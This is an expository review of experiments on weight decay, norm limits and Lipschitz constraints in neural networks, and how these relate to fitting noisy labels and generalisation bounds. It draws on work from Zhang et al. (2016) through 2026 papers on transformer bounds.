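CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the training labels with random ones and trained several networks on them, including ReLU MLPs with 512 units in each hidden layer. They also trained on the true labels with and without weight decay:

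| MLP | Labels | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | true | no | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | true | yes | 99.80% | 50.39% |
| One hidden layer | random | no | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Three hidden layers | true | no | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers | true | yes | 100.0% | 53.35% |
| Three hidden layers | random | no | 100.0% | 10.48% |

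The MLPs still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay, although Zhang and colleagues give no separate figures for those runs. AlexNet, a convolutional network, did not converge on random labels with weight decay.

They also tested a larger network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Weight decay lowered its training accuracy from 95.20% to 87.81% on random labels and from 99.53% to 90.60% on true labels, so it reduced fitting to the true labels slightly more than fitting to noise. Test accuracy with true labels still rose from 59.80% to 67.18%.

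Zhang and colleagues concluded that weight decay and similar methods are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. They also argued that Rademacher complexity gives no useful bound for networks that can fit random labels. Their argument holds for the networks as trained, but it does not contradict the theorems on weight norms, because weight decay penalises large weights without setting an upper limit on them.

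A rough calculation shows how weakly weight decay can penalise fitting random labels. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3 per example, and a perfect fit gives a loss near zero. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the penalty is 0.00025 times the squared parameter norm. Fitting the random labels therefore gives a lower total than guessing if it requires a parameter norm below about 96.

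The theorem applies only at much smaller norms. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each image so that its 2,352 pixel values have mean 0 and variance about 1, which gives it a length of about 48. For 50,000 such images and a two-layer network with one output, the norm product must be below about 1.7 for the Frobenius bound to rule out a network that can fit every set of coin-toss labels. A parameter norm of 96 allows a product of 4,600. Under a common random initialisation, a network with 512 hidden units already starts with a product of about 45.

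Accuracy is also a poor measure of a norm limit's effect, because scaling down a classifier's outputs does not change its decisions. A ReLU network without biases can therefore keep 100% accuracy at any parameter norm. A tight limit does affect the loss, because it keeps the outputs small and the loss high.

Stronger regularisation may separate noise from signal better. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compares training on real data with training on noise, using ReLU MLPs with 4,096 units per layer on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It concludes that regularisation can hinder networks from memorising noise while still letting them learn from real data.

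### Random labels under a Lipschitz limit

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) describes a direct test of a Lipschitz limit against noise, using images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with every label replaced by a random one. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and sorted their values in pairs instead of using ReLUs. Its first two weight matrices were orthogonal, so all their stretching factors equalled 1, and the last was normalised.

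The constrained network still reached high accuracy on the random labels, and its decisions were provably stable under small changes to the training images. This is possible because a classifier can keep its decision unchanged up to half the distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label, even if the labels are random.

The network's weight matrices had large Frobenius norms even though their spectral norms were tightly limited. An orthogonal matrix with 1,024 rows has a Frobenius norm of 32, the largest possible for a matrix of that shape with spectral norm 1. The product of the Frobenius norms of the first two matrices alone is 1,024. The limit on the Lipschitz constant allowed this network, which a limit on the parameter norm could have excluded.

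### Capping the norm of every layer

In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) scaled down any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a cap c after a training step, so that its norm equalled c. With D matrices, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most $c^D$. They tried the spectral norm, the largest row sum of absolute weights and the largest column sum of absolute weights.

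Their first test used 1,000 random points between −5 and 5, labelled without noise by

$$f(x) = \sin x + \tfrac{1}{5} \cos 19x$$

The target function is a slow wave with a small, fast ripple. The MLPs had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. With a cap of 1, they failed to fit even the slow wave, although its slope never exceeds 1. For each norm, they fit the slow wave but not the ripple over some range of larger caps, and fit both at still larger caps.

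Gouk and colleagues presume that the way training proceeds causes the failure at a cap of 1. For row sums, Huster and colleagues' bound on the total change in slope gives a simpler reason. The slow wave's slope changes so much between −5 and 5 that any ReLU network computing it needs a norm product of at least 3.6, which with three matrices means a cap of about 1.5 on each. Adding the ripple raises the required product to about 230 and the cap to about 6.

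A limit on Lip(f) itself would allow the network to fit the ripple much sooner as the limit was loosened. The full function is never steeper than 4.8, and a cap of 1.7 on each of three matrices already allows that slope. For caps between about 1.5 and 6, the limit on the norm product is therefore the main reason the network does not fit the ripple. But the ripple was part of the target, and the data had about 33 points for each of its waves, so a cap that removes it removes real detail.

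On photographs, the spectral cap alone helped only slightly. It helped much more in combination with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values over a small batch of examples. These are the test accuracies for VGG19, a deep convolutional network:

| Data | No cap | Spectral cap | Batch normalisation | Batch normalisation and spectral cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.39% | 88.98% | 90.45% | 93.25% |
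| CIFAR-100 | 56.14% | 57.51% | 64.17% | 70.19% |

The caps that worked did not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues chose a spectral cap of 4 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, which allows a norm product of up to about 275 billion across the 19 layers. The network underfitted with a cap of 2, which allows a product of up to about 524,000. The caps were also approximate, because a quick estimate of the spectral norm tends to be too low, and some layers ended above 4.

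The experiments closest to the plain MLP used ten datasets of numerical measurements and networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. A spectral cap alone produced no statistically significant change in test accuracy on any dataset. A row-sum cap raised accuracy significantly on two datasets and lowered it significantly on two others, including a spoken-vowel recognition dataset where it fell from 82.27% to 76.41%.

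Accuracy rose on two datasets, from 97.15% to 97.66% on one and from 85.48% to 86.90% on the other. Both are synthetic and have overlapping classes, so even a perfect classifier makes mistakes on them. This result would be expected if the cap kept the network from fitting some of the label noise, but two datasets are little evidence. Together with batch normalisation, the row-sum cap gave the highest accuracy on seven of the ten datasets, including 90.86% on the vowels.

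### Training at a fixed parameter norm

A cap still lets the network use smaller weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, instead fixed the parameter norm by rescaling all the weights after every step. They trained at many norms and plotted training and test loss against the norm, expressed as a multiple α of its value under standard initialisation.

They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new data well only much later. In their simplest experiment, one small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. Both had two hidden layers of 100 units and used tanh instead of ReLU. The training loss fell as α rose to about 1 and stayed near zero beyond that, so its plot against the norm is L-shaped. The test loss was lowest at about α = 1 and higher on both sides, which gives a U-shaped plot.

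The two curves suggest why grokking happens. A network that starts to the right of the U's lowest point can fit the training data without changing its norm much. After that, the training loss hardly pushes the weights anywhere, and weight decay slowly shrinks them. If γ is the rate of shrinkage and the best norm is $P_c$, a network that starts at norm $P_0$ needs a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{P_0}{P_c}$$

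to reach it. Halving the weight decay should double the wait. With α = 2 in the imitation task, the time needed to fit the training data did not depend on the weight decay, while the time needed to predict new data was inversely proportional to it.

Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in a ReLU MLP of depth three and width 200 on MNIST, but only after they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. The network then fitted the training images quickly and improved on the test images much later. With α = 9, the waiting time was again inversely proportional to the weight decay for values between about 0.1 and 1. With very weak decay, the network predicted well sooner than the formula implies, perhaps because training itself favours some solutions over others.

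More data widened the range of norms with a low test error. On 50,000 film reviews, training and test error had similar U shapes, so there was no gap between them to produce grokking. With 1,000 reviews and α = 6, weak grokking appeared. The network fitted the training data within 100 steps, but its test accuracy began to improve only after about 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues also removed grokking from a small transformer learning addition modulo 113 by holding its norm at α = 0.8, which made training and test accuracy rise almost together.

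The results support a link between the parameter norm and generalisation, but not the idea that a small norm helps by preventing the network from fitting label noise. Liu and colleagues did not corrupt any labels, so the large-norm networks fitted correct labels but generalised poorly to new examples. The best norm was also too large for the theorems to apply. The MNIST network's standard initial weights have a Frobenius product of about 120. For 1,000 images scaled to length 1, the bound for three matrices shows that the network cannot fit every set of coin-toss labels only if this product is below about 10.

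Rescaling the units of a ReLU network can raise its parameter norm without changing its function. A network that predicts well therefore has equivalents at every larger norm, so a large norm cannot by itself cause bad predictions. One author accepted this objection in reply and described the link between norm and prediction quality as imperfect. On this view, the experiments are about how common good and bad solutions are at each norm. When training starts from standard weights multiplied by a large α, it finds a solution that fits the training data but predicts badly, although better solutions exist at the same norm.

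This answer implies that the U curve depends on the training procedure as well as on the norm. A different initialisation, with some units scaled up and others down, could shift the curve without changing what the network can compute. The paper describes the U shape as common in practice but not provably universal.

### Equal norms with different test errors

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D’Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that networks with the same norm and training loss can differ in test error, which suggests that a small norm is not the reason weight decay helps. They trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.01 and three different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. After 250 passes through the data, they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. The runs ended with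 the same parameter norm and cross-entropy, but those that had started with large learning rates had a lower test error.

Their explanation involves the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples. Each example's contribution to the step is proportional to its remaining error. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, the cross-entropy loss approaches zero and the noise dies out. Weight decay stops the growth, so a large learning rate keeps the loss above zero and the noise continues.

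D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts like an extra penalty. On average, training then settles near a point where the following expression is stationary:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \eta \, s^2 \, \|J(w)\|_F^2$$

L is the training loss, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate and s the strength of the noise. The Jacobian J contains the rates at which the outputs change with the weights, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures how fast they change with the input. A small J does not by itself guarantee a small Lip(f).

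To test the conjecture, they trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 90 combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ, and averaged the weights over recent steps. Combinations with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors and similar Jacobian norms. As the product rose, the Jacobian norm fell steadily, while the test error fell and then rose.

D'Angelo and colleagues modified a ResNet so that multiplying its weights by a constant leaves its outputs unchanged, and projected the weights back to norm 1 after every training step. The norm was therefore the same in every run and did not limit which functions the network could compute. The test error still depended on the initial learning rate and was lowest at an intermediate value.

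These experiments show that the norm alone does not determine how well a network predicts, but they do not rule out that limiting the norm can restrict capacity. On subsets of a large CIFAR-like dataset, the networks reached zero training error at the weight decay strengths tested, so weight decay was not limiting their capacity. A stronger penalty could still have prevented an exact fit. The account of the noise is also incomplete. When D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end instead of averaging the weights, the runs' ranking by Jacobian norm was the reverse of what they expected from the theory.

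### Training against the norm product

The product of the layers' spectral norms is often a loose bound on Lip(f), so researchers have built Lipschitz-limited networks from more elaborate layers. Kuang and colleagues tested the simpler approach of penalising the product during training. They minimised the training loss plus μ times the product. At intervals, they multiplied μ by the ratio of the current product to the permitted one, so μ grew whenever the product exceeded its limit.

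They classified MNIST digits under ten limits between 10 and 100 and compared the result with four methods based on semidefinite programming. Their own method won at seven of the ten limits, but it used a new activation function that replaces each value with its cosine and sine. As the value changes, this pair moves around a circle at the same speed, so the activation never flattens the slope as an inactive ReLU does. The table gives the average training cross-entropy for this method, for the same penalty with ReLUs, and for two of the competing methods:

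| Limit on Lip(f) | Sandwich layers | Convex potential layers | Norm product, ReLU | Norm product, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00044 | 0.00031 | 0.0033 | 0.00055 |
| 27.8 | 0.0000049 | 0.000010 | 0.000020 | 0.0000017 |
| 100 | 0.000000021 | 0.00000029 | 0.000000015 | 0.0000000084 |

Limiting the norm product of a ReLU network hurt training when the limit was tight. At a limit of 10, the training loss was more than ten times that of the best method. At the three loosest limits, the plain ReLU network did better than all four elaborate methods.

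Test accuracy varied little, from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and limits, although the training loss varied by a factor of about two million. On clean digits, limits between 10 and 100 neither prevented harmful overfitting nor kept the network from learning what it needed.

A limit of 1 did more harm in the autoencoders that Kuang and colleagues trained, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Under the norm-product limit, the ReLU autoencoder matched principal component analysis, a linear method, when compressing to 8 numbers and did worse at 16, 32, 64 and 128. With the new activation function, the autoencoder's training error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis. This fits the earlier theorem that a ReLU network with spectral norms of at most 1 can keep a slope of 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear.

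### How loose a limit has to be

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of optimiser affects how small a network's Lipschitz bound can be at a given level of performance. They compared AdamW, a common optimiser, with Muon, which gives every update of a weight matrix the same small spectral norm. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each Muon step shrinks the matrix by a fraction ηλ and adds at most η to its spectral norm, so the norm cannot settle above 1/λ, which is 10 for a weight decay of 0.1.

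In a sweep of 1,600 MLPs on CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues found that Muon reached lower validation losses than AdamW, with smaller norm products. Two networks had the same test accuracy of about 45%, but the one trained with Muon and a cap on the spectral norms had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use the root mean square of a vector's coordinates as its length. With Euclidean length, the bounds are about 0.87 and 435, since the networks take 3,072 pixel values and have ten outputs.

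The network with the smaller bound withstood larger deliberate changes to the test images. But it was no more accurate on unaltered images, even though its bound was 500 times smaller, so the size of the bound is a poor predictor of how well these two networks generalise.

They then turned to transformers, the networks behind language models. The standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they rescaled its attention layers, which combine information from different words, and removed the layers that normalise its values. Accuracy here is the share of text units, or tokens, that a model with 145 million parameters predicts correctly:

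| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none, standard model | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

To match the standard model, the constrained model needed four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to rule out any function of practical interest. Its true sensitivity is probably far smaller than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. The caps were still useful for keeping training stable, since the modified transformer diverged without them.

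On a small task, a transformer performed well under a tight limit. With 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model that may not have been carefully tuned.

### Effects that the experiments mix together

Constraining the weights also changes how training proceeds. A step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so shrinking the weights acts like raising the learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues isolated this effect in a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it without weight decay and, by adjusting the learning rate over time, reproduced the whole training curve of a run with weight decay. A gain from a norm constraint may therefore come from better optimisation, and the experiments by Gouk and colleagues and by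 Liu and colleagues have no comparable control.

The experiments that enforce a Lipschitz limit also don't show which quantity reduces test error. They limit only a bound calculated from the weights, so a fall in test error could come from a smaller Lip(f), smaller Frobenius norms or a simpler arrangement of bends in the function. Gouk and colleagues' experiment on a wave with a ripple is an exception, because each quantity can be calculated separately when the input is one-dimensional.

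Most of these studies also added no noise to the labels. Zhang and colleagues did corrupt labels, but they only switched weight decay on or off. A direct test of the whole argument would corrupt a known share of the labels, train the same ReLU MLP under a series of norm limits, and measure the fit to the correct and corrupted labels separately. If the argument holds, some range of limits should let the network fit the correct labels well but the corrupted ones poorly. Shi and colleagues' simulations come close, with known noise and an adjustable penalty, but their networks had only eight units per layer, and this small size also helped to prevent them from fitting the noise.

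## Measurements of norms and Lipschitz constants in trained networks

If fitting noise requires large weights or steep slopes, networks that have memorised wrong labels should have them. Researchers can test this by training networks without capping any norm, then measuring their weight norms and slopes.

### Norms under true and random labels

In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both the product of spectral norms and the gap between training and test error were larger with random labels.

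Harder tasks also raise the norms, even when the labels are correct. Graf, Zeng and colleagues, in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. The layers' Lipschitz constants and distances from initialisation tended to be larger for harder tasks. A large norm alone therefore doesn't show that a network has fitted noise.

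The experiment in *How does memorization affect l2?* trains a ReLU MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units for 1,000 steps on between 50 and 25,600 randomly labeled examples. Each input consists of nine random numbers, and each label is one of 17 classes. Up to 1,600 examples, the increase in the parameter norm during training closely follows a constant plus a multiple of $n^{0.27}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The increase peaks at about 3,200 examples and is smaller with more examples.

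The post suggests that the peak marks the network's capacity for memorising labels. Specifying one of 17 classes takes about 4.1 bits, so if each of the network's roughly 10,000 weights can store 2 bits, it can hold about 5,000 labels. Beyond that number, the examples pull the weights in conflicting directions, and the network can no longer memorise all its labels. The fall in the norm is therefore compatible with memorising requiring large weights. But 1,000 steps may also be too few for the larger training sets. Every run used random labels, so the experiment cannot show that noise raises the norm more than correct labels do.

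### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from both sides

The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is harder to measure than a norm, because computing it exactly is NP-hard. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) bounded it from below by the steepest slope at any training input and from above by the product of the layers' spectral norms.

Both estimates were checked on a small example with two-dimensional inputs, in which a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units fitted 45 points from three overlapping classes. The lower estimate, the steepest slope at a training point, was 135.8, and the upper estimate, the norm product, was 389.1. The steepest slope on a grid of a million points was 144.2, so the lower estimate was only about 6% too small.

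In deep networks the two estimates differ greatly. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper estimate was already about $10^{27}$ before training. With the smaller ResNet18, Khromov and Singh searched for inputs with steeper slopes by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at these averaged images were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. The slope could still be much steeper at inputs they did not test. For inputs that resemble the training data, though, the lower estimate describes the network's behaviour far better than the norm product does.

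Training makes networks much steeper. Khromov and Singh trained two-layer MLPs on MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training examples with 40 inputs each. With 256 hidden units, the steepest slope grew by a factor of 63 and the norm product by a factor of 66. With 65,536 hidden units, the factors were 40 and 10. Petersen and Zech justify their assumption of small weights partly by noting that the weights of very wide networks hardly change during training. But even with 65,536 hidden units, the Lipschitz constant after training is far from its initial value.

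### Steepness peaks where a network can only just fit its labels

Khromov and Singh also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. Width here means the number of filters in the first layer, and the later layers widen in proportion. These are the slopes from one run at each width:

| Width | Number of weights | Steepest slope at the training images | Steepest slope at slightly altered images |
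|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 102 |

Images with small changes designed to mislead the network give almost the same slopes as the training images, which suggests that the training images already include points where the network is about as steep as anywhere nearby.

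The peak lies close to the interpolation threshold. Khromov and Singh expect that threshold where the number of weights equals the number of training images, which is between widths 11 and 12. A network below the threshold leaves some labels unfitted. A network at the threshold can fit them all, but only in a few ways, which tend to be steep. A larger network can fit them in many ways, including gentler ones. The lower bound on Lip(f) from the laws of robustness also falls with width. It would halve from width 20 to width 40, and the measured slope fell by a factor of 1.6 over that range.

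Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern with label noise. They corrupted 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of widths 1 to 64, without weight decay or batch normalisation. The convolutional networks first fitted every label at width 14, and the ResNets at width 5. The root mean square slope at the training images and the product of spectral norms both rose up to about these widths and then fell. The test error also peaked there. The slopes at test images and at random noise inputs followed the same curve.

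During training, the slope of narrow networks soon levelled off, with many labels still unfitted. In networks near the threshold, it kept growing while they slowly fitted the remaining labels. Wide networks fitted all the labels quickly, and then their slope hardly changed. In most layers, the weights also moved farthest from initialisation, relative to their initial size, in networks near the threshold.

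To explain the pattern, Gamba and colleagues relate the slope to the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. For a given input x, both depend on how sensitive the outputs are to the first hidden layer. Multiplying that sensitivity by x gives the rates of change with respect to the first layer's weights, and multiplying it by $W_1$ gives the slope. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|} \, \|J(x)\|_2$$

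where $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the slope at x and J(x) contains the rates of change with respect to all the weights. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent tends to keep J small. By this inequality, a small J also limits the slope at the training inputs, provided the first layer's spectral norm stays moderate. It places no limit on the slope elsewhere.

### Why more noise can make a network flatter

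Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of widths 5 to 40 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At every noise level, the steepest slope rose and then fell as the networks widened. With more noise, the peak moved to larger widths, because fitting more wrong labels takes a larger network. Even when fitted to fully random labels, the widest networks had a lower steepest slope than smaller ones did.

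At a fixed width, the slope also rose and then fell as the noise increased. It can fall because a network that can't fit the noise may do best with a flatter function. For example, if coin tosses decide all the labels and the network is too small to fit them, its best prediction is 0 everywhere, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0. More noise therefore makes a network steeper only while the network can still fit the noise.

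In other experiments, reported in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022), Dherin, Munn and colleagues found that the slope fell as they raised the share of wrong labels, both for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for an MLP on MNIST. They measured the squared slope, summed over all input and output coordinates and averaged over the training inputs. They attribute the fall to gradient descent, which on noisy labels favours weights with a small J and so, by an argument like the one above, gentle slopes. The timing of the measurement may also matter. In their weight-penalty experiment, they measured each network when its test accuracy was highest. If they did the same here, the networks may not yet have fitted much of the noise.

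Steepness is therefore an unreliable sign of fitted noise. A steep network may have barely fit correct labels, while a network with gentle slopes may be either too small to fit the noise or large enough to fit it without becoming steep. Steepness is also a poor guide to which examples are hard for a network. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 between the loss on an image and the network's slope at that image, although misclassified images had steep slopes more often than others.

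These measurements give more support to the first step of the argument for small weights. In experiments by Dherin and colleagues and by Khromov and Singh, stronger weight penalties generally produced gentler slopes at the training inputs, even though the norm products are far too large to guarantee this.

The slope can also fall without a matching fall in the norm product. Khromov and Singh trained an MLP with 256 hidden units on MNIST1D and penalised the steepest slope at the training inputs. The test loss improved while the norm product hardly changed, so at least in this small network, reducing the slope at the data helped without a tighter weight-norm bound.

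### Norms grow with the amount of correct data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that adding correctly labelled training examples makes a network's norms much larger, which should not happen if large norms meant fitted noise. They trained ReLU MLPs of depth five and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, meaning that the output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10.

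When the number of training images increased tenfold, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, the distance from initialisation grew by a factor of at least 2.5, and the product of spectral norms grew about tenfold. Fitting random labels with a fixed margin requires the product of Frobenius norms to grow at least as √n, which is a factor of 3.2 for the same increase in data. The norm product therefore grew faster on correct labels than the minimum rate proved for random labels.

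This growth undermines the generalisation bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues. Both multiply the spectral product by a measure of the distance from initialisation and divide by the margin and √n. The table shows what happened to the bounds and to the test error when the training set grew tenfold:

| Network | Bounds multiplied by | Test error multiplied by |
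|---|---|---|
| Depth five, one image per training step | 4.8 | 0.37 |
| Depth five, 32 images per training step | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.86 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the bounds grow as the network's predictions improve. In the other two rows, they shrink, but more slowly than the test error. At widths of 128 and 2,000, with one image per step, the bounds grew even faster than at 1,024.

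The weight norms grew roughly as $n^{0.3}$ with training set size $n$ even under squared error, which a network can minimise with finite weights. Their growth therefore cannot be explained by cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the weights outwards for as long as training lasts. The fixed margin of 10 does not explain why the bounds increase with $n$ either, because the median margin grew only as about $n^{0.2}$ and bounds that used it still increased.

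The parameter norm behaves in much the same way, though in a wide network the initial weights dominate it and hide the change. At width 256, the norm grew as $n^{0.42}$ once the training set exceeded about 8,000 images.

Much of the weights' movement seems to have little effect on predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same initial weights on separate training sets, and the distance from initialisation grew with n only slightly faster than the distance between the final weights. This second distance also grew when the two runs used the same images in a different order. Yet every network on the straight line between two sets of final weights had about the same test error. With 16,384 images, using small batches instead of large ones raised the bounds about a hundredfold but slightly lowered the test error.

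### Whether a better norm could rescue the bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that finding a better norm may not solve the problem, because all these bounds rely on uniform convergence. The bounds guarantee that, for all but a small share of possible training sets, training error and expected error are close for every function in a class at once. In some cases, even restricting the class to the functions that training produces does not solve the problem.

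Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, and each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is random noise spread over a million coordinates, with a length of about √32 ≈ 5.7. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sums the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

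On a new input, the first part contributes 4y to the output and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 1, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds another 32y.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the outputs to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every mirrored example wrong. The mirrored set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound can exclude only a small share of training sets, so for most of them it must also cover the mirrored set. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 1 between the error on some training set and the expected error, even though every function that training produces predicts almost perfectly.

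The weight norm is not useful for detecting a fit to noise here. The weight vector has length 6√n, and the Rademacher bound for linear functions divides this length by √n, so the bound does not improve with more data. Preferring small weights would not prevent the fit to noise either, because for the same margin on the training examples, weights that use the noise are only a third as long as weights that do not.

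Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all the moved points. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres almost everywhere but bulged around each training point far enough to include the matching point on the other sphere.

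They conjecture that large networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale, with small irregularities around the training data. They also consider a milder possibility, that the outputs have bumps at the training points that raise the margins without moving the decision boundary. Like the narrow tents that can fit noise in high dimensions, such bumps would leave most predictions unchanged. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence that such bumps explain why the bounds fail.

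The argument only partly weakens the case for small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter studied training without explicit regularisation, and they state that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay. The Rademacher theorems remain valid for a norm budget fixed in advance. The experiments show that ordinary training does not keep to a budget small enough for those theorems to explain its success.

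### Norms as predictors of test error

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues tested this for more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different settings. Several norm-based measures correlated negatively with the gap between training and test error, so networks with larger norms tended to generalise better. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, for example, small batches raised the norms and lowered the test error.

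In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averaging over many settings can hide where a measure succeeds and where it fails. They argued for judging each measure by how well it performs across different settings, including those where it does worst. For example, the distance from initialisation stays about constant or falls as a network widens, which fits the good performance of wide networks. But it rises as the training set grows, even though the test error falls. The measure would therefore look useful in a study that varied only the width, but not in one that varied only the amount of data.

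### How much of the norm a network needs

The norms of a trained network also depend on the training method. When Khromov and Singh replaced plain gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, both of their estimates of the Lipschitz constant rose sharply. A large norm may therefore reflect the training method more than what the task requires.

Graf and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a ResNet18 and the distance of its weights from initialisation, and asked how tight the limits could be before the test error rose above that of an unconstrained network. The limits could be much tighter than the values that unconstrained training reached, and Graf and colleagues call this difference excess capacity. Roughly the same limits worked for easy and hard tasks, although unconstrained training produced larger norms on the hard ones.

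This is good evidence for the third step of the argument, that the target still fits within the budget. Real image tasks need much smaller norms than trained networks have, and a harder task does not necessarily need a looser budget. The limits were lower than usual, but not necessarily low enough for a theorem to rule out fitting random labels. When Graf and colleagues compared existing complexity bounds on convolutional networks with 6 and 11 layers, they needed a scale up to $10^{40}$. They describe the generalisation guarantees that follow from such bounds as typically vacuous, meaning that the guarantees allow an error rate of 100%.

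### Recent bounds and their values

Lei and Xie obtain norm-based bounds below 1 only for two-layer networks. For deep networks, recent work has improved how the bounds grow more than it has improved their values.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, start from the observation that many trained weight matrices stretch a few directions strongly and the rest only slightly. Their bound treats the strong directions as a low-rank matrix, one that acts in only a few directions, and measures the remainder by its Frobenius norm. After training, one can choose the cutoff between the two parts separately for each matrix. On a family of small published language models, the main factor in their bound grew much more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor in an earlier norm-based bound.

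At one extreme, the bound uses only the rank. With L layers of width k and matrices of rank r, the main factor is then

$$\frac{L\sqrt{rk}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 12 layers of width 768 and full rank, this falls below 1 only with more than 85 million examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If every matrix had rank 10, about 1.1 million examples would be enough. The gain at this extreme comes from having fewer directions to account for, as in a parameter count, while the spectral norms only have to stay within fixed limits.

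In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) classify norm-based bounds as computable but vacuous. They obtain useful bounds for deep networks by training a second, simpler model with a tight error guarantee and counting how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the simpler model is wrong too or the two disagree. The network's error rate is therefore at most the simpler model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If these rates are guaranteed to be at most 5% and 3%, the network is wrong on at most 8% of new inputs.

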